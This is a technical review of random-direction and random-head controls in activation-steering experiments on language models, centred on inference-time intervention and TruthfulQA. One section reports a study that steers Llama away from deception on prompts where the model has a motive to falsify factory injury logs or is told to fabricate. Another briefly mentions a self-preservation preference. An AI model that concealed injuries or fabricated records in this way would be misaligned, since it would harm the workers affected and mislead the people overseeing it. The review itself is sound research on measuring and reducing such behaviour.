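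However, the gap is only 2.2 times ITI's own standard deviation. A run two standard deviations below 42.3% would score 32.4%, barely above the random arm. Li and colleagues don't say whether 42.3% is from one run or the average of all five. If it is the average, and the runs are independent, a 95% interval for the gap is about 5 to 17 points. Treating the runs as independent is generous, because they all reuse the same 817 questions. More splits would therefore have given a better estimate of ITI's advantage in this experiment, where more random vectors would have added little.

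None of these figures includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Both arms answer the same questions, so a researcher can estimate this uncertainty by comparing the arms question by question. Suppose that ITI gives true answers to 45% of 817 questions and a random direction to 32%. Treating the arms as separate samples gives a 95% interval of 4.7 points either side of the 13-point gap. Suppose also that only ITI is right on 18% of the questions, only the random direction is right on 5%, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. The paired interval is then 3.2 points either side, because the questions on which the arms agree no longer add noise.

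### Random vectors in later experiments

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, used six random directions as a control for steering Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct away from deception. Some prompts only gave the model a reason to deceive. In one, the model compiles safety logs for a factory, and reporting an injury would lead to heavy fines. Other prompts told it outright to fabricate. The table compares the random directions with a mean-difference direction computed from prompts with explicit instructions to deceive or be honest. A negative coefficient pushes away from deception, and lower scores mean less fabrication.

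| Coefficient | Reason to deceive: random | Reason to deceive: learned | Told to fabricate: random | Told to fabricate: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 6.2 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| −0.5 | 4.5–7.0 | 1.0 | 89.0–92.8 | 66.5 |
| −1 | 4.1–10.5 | 1.3 | 82.7–92.3 | 6.9 |
| −1.5 | 3.1–11.8 | 3.7 | 76.8–92.5 | 6.1 |

On the prompts that only gave a reason to deceive, the learned direction scored below all six random ones at the two weaker settings, for a p-value of 0.14 each time. These can't be multiplied together, because both settings use the same vectors. At −1.5, the learned direction's 3.7 falls inside the random range. At least one random direction did better, so the p-value is 0.29 or higher. (The true number of independent draws could be smaller still, as Luikham lists only three random seeds for the six directions.)

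The overlap at −1.5 doesn't show that the learned direction is no better than a random one, because the starting score was only 6.2 and there was very little fabrication left to remove. When the model had been told to fabricate, there was much more to remove, and the learned direction finished 70 points below the lowest random score. A random control is most informative when the unsteered model scores far from both ends of the scale.

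The scores are averages of ratings from 0 to 100 by another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, not the share of replies that contain a fabrication. An average of 6.2 could come from a few thoroughly dishonest replies among many honest ones. Luikham therefore looked separately at the replies that had scored at least 50 without steering. At −1, the learned direction brought 97% of these below 50, which is less impressive given that random directions did the same for 35% of them on average.

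Random directions did so well here because a reply that is already bad has more room to improve than to get worse. Across all prompts, at least one random direction raised the average score to 10.5, so it must have made some other replies more dishonest. For the same reason, a count of the answers that ITI changes from false to true needs to be reported with the same count for random directions and the number of answers that changed from true to false.

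In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared a random vector with a truth vector during fine-tuning. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Mistral, to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking. The training moved the models' internal representations of hazardous texts along a chosen vector while holding those of ordinary texts in place. Unlike ITI, this method permanently changes the model's weights and adds nothing to its activations when it answers. Any change on TruthfulQA is a side effect of training on unrelated texts, so the results are only indirect evidence about ITI.

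| Model | Vector | Written answers (points gained) | Multiple choice (points gained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Random | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | Truth | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Random | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Truth | 12.7 | 6.6 |

The truth vector, a probe's weight vector, gained more than the random vector in every row. But the written-answer gains are averages of four measures of word overlap with reference answers, and on one of these, BLEU, the random vector gained more on Zephyr (2.5 points against 0.7). When Dang and colleagues instead trained Zephyr to remove the component of its representations along a random vector, the written-answer measures rose by about 4 points, not far short of the 5.3 from adding the truth vector. The multiple-choice scores hardly changed. Too few random vectors were tested to tell whether another would have gained 4 points or nothing.

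*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* also used a single random vector as its control. This vector had an effect of 6.6 points (95% interval 1.9 to 11.2), so it was clearly not neutral. But the interval was calculated from 100 matched pairs of stories, so it reflects variation between stories, not between random vectors.

Reversing a vector helps to separate effects that depend on its sign from those of the disturbance itself. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, so any effect that changes sign with the vector should cancel out over many draws. The average shift of 1.12 that Luo and colleagues found with random vectors must therefore come almost entirely from the disturbance, which tends to make the model correct the user whichever way the vector points. By contrast, their steering vector shifted the preference by 4.23 in one direction and by −3.90 when reversed. Half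 the difference between these numbers, 4.07, is the part that depends on the sign, and half their sum, 0.17, is the part that doesn't.

### Running and reporting the control

A researcher repeating the random-direction control for ITI could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the number of draws before looking at any scores. Nineteen is the minimum for one comparison at the 0.05 level, and 99 is the minimum at 0.01. Two comparisons at 0.05, such as True × Info and MC1, take 39 draws with a strict correction. On all 817 questions, 19 draws require about 15,500 answers and 99 require about 81,000.
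2. Put every draw through the same steps as the mean difference, with the same heads, the same split and either the same search for α or the same target for the size of the push.
3. Run each random vector with both signs, which doubles the number of answers. The two runs still count as one draw, and the ranking should use the sign as originally drawn.
4. Publish the score of every draw, or at least the number of draws, their mean, and the lowest and highest scores. Give the unsteered score and the p-value from the rank rule alongside them.
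5. Calculate a paired interval over questions. Draw 817 questions at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each question together, and recompute the gap between ITI and the average random draw. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. For True × Info, each repetition has to recompute the True and Info scores separately before multiplying them.
6. Repeat the whole comparison on several splits and report the variation between them separately, since for ITI it may well be larger than the variation between random draws.

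## Steering random heads with mean-difference offsets

If steering random heads with their own mean-difference offsets raises True × Info as much as steering the probe-selected heads, then ranking heads by probe accuracy contributes nothing to the gain.

### What steering every head can show

Li and colleagues did not test random heads, but they tried two other ways of choosing where to steer LLaMA-7B. In one, they steered all 1,024 heads. In the other, they chose individual coordinates instead of whole heads. They trained a single probe on the combined outputs of all the heads, a vector of 131,072 numbers, and steered the 6,144 coordinates with the largest probe weights, the same number of coordinates as in 48 heads. This joint probe was 84.4% accurate, barely above the 83.3% of the best single head.

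| Where they steered | Best α | True × Info (%) | True (%) | MC1 (%) | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 5 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 28.3 | 2.19 | 0.08 |
| Single coordinates | 15 | 39.2 | 55.3 | 28.7 | 4.01 | 1.95 |
| Probe-selected heads | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 | 2.41 | 0.27 |

Steering single coordinates gave the most true answers but badly damaged the model. Cross-entropy rose from 2.16 to 4.01, and only 71% of the answers were informative (True × Info divided by True), compared with 94% for the probe-selected heads.

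Steering all the heads does not compare the selected heads with the others, because it includes both. The selected heads' offsets were a quarter as large at α = 5 as at α = 20, and the other heads received offsets too. The lower score could mean that the other heads are useless, or that they are useful but the model cannot tolerate so many offsets at full strength. The two conditions also disturbed the model by different amounts. As a rough correction, dividing each gain by the square root of its KL divergence gives about 17 for all heads and 23 for the selected ones, which removes much of the gap. On MC1 the gap is only half a point, or about four questions.

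The comparison also depends on retuning the steering strength α. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) steered different numbers of heads in Llama2-7B-Chat, apparently without lowering α as they added more. Steering the top ten heads in ITI's ranking raised MC1 from the unsteered model's 28.5% to 31.4%, but steering all 1,024 lowered it to 17.8%.

### Random heads on Alpaca

Wang and Veitch added the missing comparison on Alpaca-7B, with 16 heads in each set. They attribute this number to ITI, but Li and colleagues chose 48, so the experiment tests a smaller intervention than the standard one. Wang and Veitch also collected activations differently, putting an unrelated question after each labelled answer and recording the heads' activations at the end of that question, which is closer to where the model would begin a new answer.

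The experiment tested 16 random sets of heads at several strengths and used GPT-judge to score the answers. The selected heads scored higher on True × Info, while the random ones often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The selected heads also had a better trade-off between MC1 and KL divergence, so differences in how much the interventions disturbed the model are unlikely to fully explain the result.

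Wang and Veitch report a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in True × Info, but they don't name the test or say what counts as one observation. Ranking the selected set against 16 random sets can't give a p-value below 1/17, or about 0.06, so the calculation must have used further assumptions, such as a bell-shaped distribution of scores, or counted more than one observation per set.

A one-sample t-test comparing the 16 random scores with the selected heads' score would give a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ if the selected heads scored only about 2.7 standard deviations above the random average. This tests whether the *average* random set does worse, and the p-value shrinks as the number of draws grows, even if the random scores remain equally spread out. It doesn't measure the chance that another random set would match the selected heads, which is about 1% for the same gap if the random scores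 are normally distributed.

If the analysis instead treated each strength or each question as a separate observation, the p-value would be too small for another reason. A set of heads produces similar scores at neighbouring strengths, so ten strengths don't provide ten independent comparisons. The result is still good evidence that these 16 heads beat a typical random set, but 16 draws provide little information about how rare an equally good set would be.

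### Noisy offsets at weak heads

Because ITI uses the same labelled answers to choose the heads and to compute their offsets, the heads with the lowest probe accuracy also tend to get the noisiest offsets, as Wang and Veitch warn. A simple model can show how serious this problem is likely to be. Suppose that a head's activations vary equally in all 128 dimensions and that the averages for true and false answers lie $d$ standard deviations apart. The cosine between the estimated direction and the real one is then roughly

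$$\cos \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 128\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of true and false answers. The second term under the root is the squared length of the noise. Wang and Veitch trained on 60% of the questions, which have about 1,570 true and 2,010 false answers. In their few-shot comparison, Li and colleagues used only 5%, or about 130 true and 170 false answers.

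| Best possible accuracy | Gap $d$ | Cosine with 60% of questions | Cosine with 5% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 56% | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 69% | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 84% | 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

With 60% of the questions, noise is a serious problem only for heads very close to chance, but with 5% it affects even moderately accurate heads, and the direction for a head with 52% accuracy is no better than a random one. Real offsets are probably noisier, because answers to the same question are similar and so carry less information than the same number of unrelated answers.

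ITI scales every direction to unit length before multiplying it by ασ, so a head whose probe accuracy is near chance still gets a full-sized push in a largely arbitrary direction. At such heads, the random-head control is close to a random-direction control.

An experimenter can check for noisy directions by computing each one twice, on separate halves of the training questions. In the simple model with 60% of the questions, the two estimates would have a cosine of about 0.93 at a head with 84% accuracy and 0.03 at one with 52%. Sampling only heads with a cosine above 0.5 would limit the random control to heads with at least about 60% accuracy. If those heads still steered much worse than the selected ones, noisy directions would be a less likely explanation for the gap.

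### Which heads to draw

Wang and Veitch drew random heads from all 1,024. This is the simplest method, but the random heads can differ from the selected ones in several ways at once.

| Where the control heads come from | What could explain a worse score than the selected heads |
|---|---|
| All heads | Lower probe accuracy, a different depth in the model, a smaller push or a noisier offset |
| The same layers as the selected heads | Lower probe accuracy, a smaller push or a noisier offset |
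| The same layers, with offsets of similar length | Lower probe accuracy or a noisier offset |
| The lowest-ranked heads | Any of the causes listed for all heads, with the noisiest offsets of all |

Depth matters because an offset in the tenth layer passes through 22 more layers, which can amplify or cancel it, while an offset in the last layer goes almost straight to the output. Li and colleagues found truth-related information mostly in the early to middle layers of LLaMA-7B, so a uniform draw would include too many late heads. In other models, the most accurate heads may be spread more evenly. *The Truth Stays in the Family* reports that 80% of the 20 most accurate heads in LLaVA-1.5, which also reads images, are in layers 10 to 31, about two heads more than expected by chance, since those layers contain 69% of all heads.

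Experimenters can control for depth by replacing each selected head with a random head from the same layer. *ObserverBench* (2026) uses a strict version of this control for eight heads that seem to help a model retrieve a value from its prompt. Each control head has outputs of similar size to those of the head it replaces, and comes from the same layer and the same group of heads with shared keys and values (intermediate vectors that attention uses). On 256 new prompts, overwriting the eight heads' outputs with their averages hurt retrieval much more than doing the same to the controls. This experiment removes information instead of adding an offset, but the same matching would work for ITI.

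A random set can also include some of the selected heads. If both sets contain 16 of the model's 1,024 heads, they share 16 × 16/1,024 = 0.25 heads on average, and about 22% of random sets contain at least one selected head. Over 16 draws, the total overlap is about four heads, too few to matter much. With ITI's usual 48 heads, the expected overlap rises to 2.25 heads, and about 91% of random sets contain at least one selected head.

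Excluding the selected heads from the random draw gives a cleaner estimate of how much they add. However, the p-value from ranking the scores assumes that the selected set could itself have been drawn, and excluding its heads makes that impossible. For a significance test, it is therefore better to draw from all the heads, or from all those in the relevant layers.

Using the lowest-ranked heads as the control gives the starkest contrast, but these heads are not a neutral baseline. Zhan and colleagues ran a similar test on whole layers of Llama2-7B-Chat, steering either the five highest-ranked or the five lowest-ranked layers. For a preference for self-preservation, one of the behaviours tested, the unsteered model gave the matching answer a probability of 0.534. Steering the top layers moved this to 0.618 in one direction and 0.322 in the other. Steering the bottom layers lowered it in both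 directions, to 0.490 and 0.355. The bottom layers therefore had a large effect, but much of it did not depend on the direction of steering. A similar side effect in a truthfulness experiment could make steering the lowest-ranked heads look helpful or harmful for reasons unrelated to truth.

### Varying heads and directions together

A random-head control and a random-direction control each change one part of the method, so running both on the same questions shows whether the gain needs both parts. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, ran both controls on mathematical problems instead of truthfulness questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for direct answers, without working, and sorted the problems by whether it got them right. They recorded each head's activations just before the answer began. The head's direction runs from its average activation on the problems the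 model got wrong to its average on those it got right. The offset has the same form as in ITI.

They select heads by their predicted effect on the output. Correct answers tended to begin with the word "To", as in "To find the total", and incorrect ones with a dollar sign, which opens a formula. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the distributions of the first token in correct and incorrect answers, and let $W_U$ be the matrix that converts the final residual stream into a score for each token. The selection score for a head is

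$$s = \big\langle W_U^\top (p_+ - p_-),\; \sigma Q\theta \big\rangle .$$

A head's score is high if adding its offset to the residual stream would favour the first tokens of correct answers. Dutta and colleagues search only a few late layers and steer the eight heads with the highest scores. In the control experiment, they keep α fixed and use all 500 competition-style problems in MATH-500.

| Heads | Direction | Accuracy (%) | Problems solved |
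|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.8 | 204 |
| Selected | Learned | 45.0 | 225 |
| Random | Learned | 41.1 | 205.5 |
| Selected | Random | 39.7 | 198.5 |

The half problems suggest that both control scores are averages over several draws, but Dutta and colleagues don't say how many. They conclude that the method needs both the right heads and the right direction. The results fit that conclusion, though the effects are small. Their main results list a higher unsteered accuracy for the same model on this benchmark, 42.4%, which would reduce the gain from 4.2 points to 2.6. They also call the random direction "actively harmful", but it lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, less than the difference between the two unsteered baselines.

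Some of the random sets must have contained selected heads, because the random and selected heads came from the same layers. In a comparison of layers, steering only the last layer, which has 32 heads, worked best for this model. If the control also used that layer, a random set of eight would include two selected heads on average, and 93% of random sets would include at least one. This overlap should have made the random arm stronger, especially since steering a single head can have a large effect. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, steering only the top-ranked head gained 10 points, compared with 18.7 for all eight.

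The random heads might still have failed for at least two reasons. Only a quarter of the random sets would contain the top-ranked head. The other heads in the layer may also have had negative scores. If so, their offsets would push the model away from a good opening and cancel some of the benefit. A random head could therefore represent correctness quite well and still lower the score.

The selected heads were probably also steered more strongly than the random ones at the same α, because the selection score rises with the length of a head's offset. Dutta and colleagues corrected for differences in offset length when they compared layers, by matching the summed lengths of the offsets, but in the random-head control they matched only α and the number of heads.

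The gain is also more specific than the name "correctness direction" suggests. Steering the selected heads makes the model more likely to open with "To" and work through the problem, even though the prompt asks for a direct answer. In the main results, its average answer on MATH-500 grew from 345 to 515 tokens. The control shows that certain late heads are good at triggering this behaviour, but they aren't necessarily where the model represents whether it is right.

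Dutta and colleagues also tested ITI's method of choosing heads, steering the eight with the highest probe accuracy along the same kind of direction. Accuracy fell in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. On MATH-500, Llama dropped from 42.4% to 23.6% and Qwen3-4B from 55.2% to 30.6%. Only Llama on GSM8K improved, from 66.8% to 73.8%. The steered figures are the best results for strengths between 8 and 32. A strength close to zero would leave the model nearly unchanged, so some of the drop may come from not testing weaker steering. Even so, steering the heads whose probes best predicted a correct answer often reduced accuracy, so probe accuracy is an unreliable way to choose heads outside the setting that Wang and Veitch tested.

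### Do the selected heads hold special information?

Several experiments suggest that information about truth is widespread among heads, so a lack of it may not explain poor steering with random heads. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, trained a probe on every head of three models. They then classified statements as true or false by averaging the outputs of one probe per layer, taken from either the best head in that layer or a random one. Averaged over 50 random draws, the random heads' AUC was within 0.7 points of the best heads' in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Even using the worst head in each layer lowered AUC by only 0.5 to 3.7 points.

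A single random head may still be much worse than the best one, because averaging over about 30 layers hides the weakness of individual heads. But the heads seem to share much of their information, since the average correlation between their probes' outputs within a layer was 0.65 to 0.75.

Guo and colleagues did not steer the models, and their head comparison did not include TruthfulQA, where Li and colleagues found that many heads performed at chance. Both results could be right, since judging a plain statement may be easier than judging an answer to a question built around a misconception. Plain statements would be a good source of offsets for a random-head experiment. If nearly every head can separate true statements from false ones, nearly every head has a reliable mean difference. If steering random heads with these offsets still failed, that would be strong evidence that a head's access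 to the information isn't enough for steering to work.

Heads also rank similarly across related models, which is evidence that the ranking is more than noise. *The Truth Stays in the Family* compares the accuracies of probes on heads in related models, where the probes classify whether an answer fits a text or image. The accuracies in a base model and in versions further trained to handle images had correlations of 0.77 to 0.98. These correlations fell to 0.51–0.64 when the two models' probes used different datasets, so the ranking depends partly on the choice of data, but much of it remains.

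The further training hardly changed the attention heads' weights, which helps explain why the ranking stayed stable. With Mistral-7B, an unrelated model, the correlation was only 0.04 to 0.08. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect the fifth head of one model to resemble the fifth head of another. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that Mistral lacks truth-related heads. Nor does a stable ranking show that the top heads are the best ones to steer.

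The same paper tests the ranking by multiplying each head's output by a factor that rises with its probe accuracy, instead of adding an offset. The control uses random factors. On questions about objects in images, LLaVA-NeXT answered 87.7% correctly when unmodified, 88.3% with the accuracy-based factors and 87.1% with random ones. But the accuracy-based factors ranged from 1 to 1.3 and the random ones from 0 to 2, so the control disturbed the model much more. Shuffling the accuracy-based factors among the heads would have been fairer, because it changes only which head gets which factor.

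Zhan and colleagues show that a very different set of heads can work better than ITI's. For each head, they train a small network that compresses its activations into a short sequence of codes, then rank the heads by how well these codes separate true answers from false ones. This method can pick up patterns that ITI's probes would miss, because those probes use only a weighted sum of the activations. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their top 48 heads had little overlap with ITI's. Two random sets of 48 from this model's 784 heads would share about three.

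They then steered both sets along mean-difference directions and scored the answers with GPT-5 mini.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | True (%) | Info (%) | True × Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76.1 | 22.7 | 17.2 | 40.2 |
| ITI's heads | 57.5 | 25.8 | 14.8 | 24.5 |
| Zhan and colleagues' heads | 80.6 | 39.8 | 32.1 | 44.4 |

Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI fails here because this model's heads share keys and values in groups, unlike LLaMA-7B's. Part of the difference could also come from steering strength, since they reduce it at heads with lower scores and ITI does not. They tested this on Llama2-7B-Chat by steering both sets of heads without the reduction. At strengths of 5 and 10, the two sets gave MC1 scores within 0.4 points of each other, but at 20, steering the heads they chose gave 38.1% and steering ITI's gave 26.1%.

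These comparisons don't include random heads, and the outcome on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could be quite different from the one on Alpaca. Steering ITI's heads lowered Qwen's True × Info by 2.4 points, so steering random heads with no effect would have scored higher.

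## Training offsets at random heads

When Wang and Veitch steered random heads with mean-difference offsets, Alpaca's answers hardly improved. But those offsets may have been wrong for those heads. In a stronger test, researchers find the best offsets they can for each set of heads, then compare the sets again.

Wang and Veitch ran this test on the same 16 random sets. They trained the offsets, using an optimiser to adjust each one step by step so that the model favoured true answers over false ones. If the choice of heads matters, the best offsets at the probe-selected heads should still beat the best offsets elsewhere. They call the trained edits "optimal", but training can't guarantee the best edit, so a set of heads that fails could still have a working offset that the optimiser missed.

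### Turning answers into preferences

TruthfulQA lists several true and several false answers to each question. Wang and Veitch combined them into pairs, each with a question $x$, a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$. Their training questions gave 6,560 pairs, or about 13 per question. Matching every true answer (3.2 per question on average) with every false one (4.1) would give roughly the same number.

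Pairs like these are the usual data for preference learning, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Wang and Veitch used a version called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which minimises

$$\sum_i \left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^+|x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+|x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^-|x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^-|x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2 .$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for an answer and $\pi_\phi$ is the edited model's. The first logarithm measures how much the edit has raised the probability of the true answer, and the second does the same for the false answer. Training tries to make the difference between them equal to a fixed target, 1/(2τ). (Wang and Veitch print "argmax" in front of the sum, which would drive the difference away from the target. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the same expression as a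 loss, which training minimises.)

Wang and Veitch tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which correspond to targets from 5 down to 1. Suppose a false answer is four times as likely as the true one under the original model. Reaching a target of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the true answer by about 2.7, so the false answer is still about 1.5 times as likely. Reaching a target of 5 multiplies them by about 148, which makes the true answer about 37 times as likely. With a large τ, training can reach its target and still leave many false answers more likely than the true ones.

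The squared loss also increases when the difference exceeds its target, which keeps the edited model fairly close to the original. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) contrasts IPO in this respect with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related method whose solution has no such limit. Staying close to the original is useful here because an edit that distorted the model too much could make its answers less informative.

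The objective uses only TruthfulQA's reference answers and doesn't reward informativeness. So when Wang and Veitch score the edited model on True × Info, they are testing whether the training carries over to answers the model writes itself.

### Writing a weight change as an offset

Wang and Veitch started from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model by freezing its weights and training a small addition to them. They used the simplest addition, a rank-one matrix, which is the product of two vectors.

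Let $o$ be the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, stacked into one vector of 4,096 numbers, and let $Q$ be the matrix that carries this vector into the residual stream. Adding the rank-one matrix $b\,u^\top$ to $Q$ gives

$$(Q + b\,u^\top)\,o = Qo + (u \cdot o)\,b .$$

The layer does its ordinary computation and then adds the vector $b$ multiplied by the number $u \cdot o$, which sets the strength of the intervention. In ITI the strength is the same for every token, but here it depends on the heads' current output. It can be close to zero for one token and large for the next, and it can change sign.

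The vector $b$ is in the residual stream, so it doesn't belong to any particular head. Wang and Veitch therefore replace $b$ with $Qv$, which splits into one term per head:

$$(u \cdot o)\,Qv = (u \cdot o)\sum_{h=1}^{32} Q^h v^h .$$

$Q^h$ is the part of $Q$ that belongs to head $h$, and $v^h$ is a vector of 128 numbers that plays the same role as ITI's offset at that head. Keeping $v^h$ at zero for all heads outside a chosen set confines the edit to that set.

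This restricts where the edit writes, but it doesn't restrict where the edit reads. Written out in full, the strength is

$$u \cdot o = \sum_{h=1}^{32} u^h \cdot o^h ,$$

and the procedure that Wang and Veitch describe places no restriction on $u$. Every head in the layer can influence the strength, including heads outside the chosen set. Suppose that head 5 responds to questions about superstitions and that head 20 is the only head in the random set. Training could give head 5 a large weight in $u$, and the edit would then push through head 20 mainly when the question is about a superstition. The push would go through a random head, but the information controlling it would come from a different one.

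Most of the trained numbers are for reading. A single-head edit has 4,096 numbers for reading and 128 for writing. Sixteen random heads fall in about 13 different layers on average, so an edit to all of them has about 52,000 numbers for reading and 2,048 for writing. Wang and Veitch note that a constant could replace $u \cdot o$, but they kept the flexible version because it comes closer to the best possible edit.

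A stricter test would also set $u^h$ to zero outside the chosen heads. If random heads then did much worse, that would mean the original edits had relied on information from the rest of the layer.

### What the trained edits achieved

Wang and Veitch first trained the edit on every head in every layer. The resulting model had a nearly perfect trade-off between truthful and informative answers, far better than ITI's. They use this result as the ceiling for all the other edits and describe it as fine-tuning the entire model, although the edit only adds one rank-one matrix to each layer's attention output. A broader change could do little better, since the score is already nearly perfect.

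They then restricted the edit to the 16 probe-selected heads, and it did about as well as the ceiling. But edits trained for the 16 random sets were "often just as effective", so the first result isn't good evidence that the probe-selected heads in particular control truthfulness. The random heads could also make the model more truthful, even though the mean-difference offsets had failed to do it.

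Wang and Veitch don't specify how close a score had to be to count as equally effective. At most 327 questions remained for validation and testing. With 327 questions, a True score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus four points, so the selected heads could have a small advantage that the experiment would not detect.

Training an offset at a random head can make answers more truthful even if the head has no connection to truth. Each head can write only to a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Suppose that pushing the stream in some direction $g$ makes answers more truthful, and that a head's subspace is unrelated to $g$. The best vector the head can write still has a cosine of about $\sqrt{128/4096} \approx 0.18$ with $g$, while a random vector from the same head typically has a cosine of only 0.016. A trained offset would therefore be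 about 11 times as effective as a random one of the same length.

About 18% of the trained push would go in the useful direction, and the sideways part could disturb the model. Using more heads reduces this problem. If 16 heads each write a vector of length one and the useful direction is the same everywhere, their useful parts add up to 2.8, while their sideways parts partly cancel and total about 3.9. The cosine of the combined vector with $g$ is then 0.58. Real heads differ in how well they can write in a given direction, so training an offset at a single head should be less reliable than training offsets at 16.

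Wang and Veitch sampled 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each, to rule out the possibility that using 16 heads gave training too much freedom. Five matched the ceiling, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. If the same proportion holds across the model, about 210 heads can do this, though the sample is small and the 95% interval runs from about 70 to 430.

Wang and Veitch conclude that no single head is the privileged location for truthfulness, and five successes are enough to support that. However, 19 of the 24 heads did not match the ceiling, so the choice of head matters. The experiment is also weak evidence on whether probe accuracy helps to find the good heads. A random sample of 24 contains about one of the 48 most accurate heads on average, and five randomly chosen heads would include none of those 48 about 79% of the time. Training an edit at each of the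 16 selected heads separately would be more informative. If many more than a fifth of them succeeded, probe accuracy would be a useful guide.

Wang and Veitch also used higher learning rates for edits with fewer heads, because those edits benefited from larger steps. The rate was 0.0001 for all heads, 0.0005 for 16 heads and 0.002 for single heads. A single head probably needs a much larger offset to have the same total effect. Wang and Veitch compared how well the edits worked, but not how large an offset each one needed.

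The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, but it was smaller than with mean-difference offsets. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might be special for what the model "knows", even if not for what it writes, but they don't regard this as rigorous evidence.

The advantage may have a simpler explanation. The probes used to select these heads were trained to separate TruthfulQA's true reference answers from its false ones, and the multiple-choice task tests almost the same distinction. The heads could be good at distinguishing these answers, including by their style, without having any special influence on what the model writes.

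### Constant offsets in LoFiT

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, also trained offsets, but viewed careful head selection more favourably. Their method, LoFiT, first trains a set of scaling factors for every head, which can strengthen or weaken each of the head's activations, with a penalty that keeps most of the factors small. It then selects the heads with the largest scaling factors, discards the factors, and trains one offset for each selected head.

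These offsets are constant, as in ITI, so no other head can affect their strength. On TruthfulQA, Yin and colleagues trained them with DPO on pairs of true and false answers. They steered about 3% of the heads (16 in Gemma-7B, 32 in Llama 2-7B and 48 in Llama 2-13B). To test the selection step, they kept the offset training and changed only how they chose the heads.

| Heads and offsets | Gemma-7B, MC1 (%) | Llama 2-7B, MC1 (%) | Llama 2-13B, MC1 (%) |
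|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.5 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| ITI: probe-selected heads, untrained offsets | 29.7 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| Random heads, trained offsets | 55.2 | 46.6 | 54.3 |
| Probe-selected heads, trained offsets | 56.7 | 57.1 | 56.5 |
| LoFiT's heads, trained offsets | 60.5 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| Heads from the layers with the best probes, trained offsets | 46.7 | 52.6 | 31.5 |

Training the offsets mattered far more than choosing the heads. Random heads with trained offsets beat ITI by 13 to 26 points. Their gain over no steering was 94% of the probe-selected heads' gain on Gemma-7B, 92% on Llama 2-13B and 63% on Llama 2-7B.

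The selected heads still did better in all three models. On Gemma-7B and Llama 2-13B the gaps are only 1.5 and 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, since a score of 55% on 817 questions has a 95% confidence interval of more than three points either side. The 10.5-point gap on Llama 2-7B is too large to be chance variation across questions, but it could still arise if the randomly chosen heads happened to be unusually poor. Yin and colleagues averaged their main results over two random seeds, so the random score may come from only one or two sets of heads. They also list a single learning rate for each model and task. If they tuned it on the selected heads and reused it for the random ones, the random heads were at a disadvantage.

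Choosing heads by a plausible rule can be worse than choosing them at random. On Llama 2-13B, heads from the layers with the best probes scored 31.5%, barely above the unsteered model and 23 points below random heads. This rule puts nearly all the offsets in one layer, whereas random heads are spread through the model. Yin and colleagues also found that drawing the same number of random heads from each layer worked worse than drawing them freely, so spread can't fully explain the difference.

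Yin and colleagues also trained LoFiT on two reasoning tasks. In CLUTRR, the model must work out how two characters in a short story are related. In MQuAKE, it must answer a two-step question as if some fact were different. The researchers then trained offsets for one task at the heads LoFiT had selected for another.

For TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, heads chosen for the same task worked significantly better in all three models. On TruthfulQA, using another task's heads lowered scores by up to 10 points, and on Llama 2-13B it was sometimes worse than using random heads. For CLUTRR, the choice made little difference. The sets for different tasks shared less than a third of their heads, though still more than expected by chance. When Yin and colleagues repeated the selection with a different random seed, LoFiT chose approximately the same heads.

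This is good evidence that some heads are better places than others to train an offset for truthfulness. It doesn't show that the model stores truth-related information in those heads, because LoFiT selects heads by how much training changes them. A head could rank highly because its output strongly influences the relevant answers, even if its activations don't distinguish true from false.

### Why the two experiments differ

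The experiments differ in many ways at once.

| | Wang and Veitch | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Alpaca-7B | Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B, Llama 2-13B |
| Heads steered | 16 or 1 | 16, 32 or 48 |
| Training questions | About 490 | 326 |
| Training objective | IPO | DPO |
| Strength of the push | Varies with the outputs of the whole layer | Constant |
| Main measure for random heads | True × Info on written answers | MC1 |

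The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. Both papers find that probe-selected heads outperform random ones on multiple choice. Wang and Veitch's stronger claim, that random heads are often just as good, is about written answers. Yin and colleagues tested written answers only with LoFiT's own heads, so none of their results contradict that claim.

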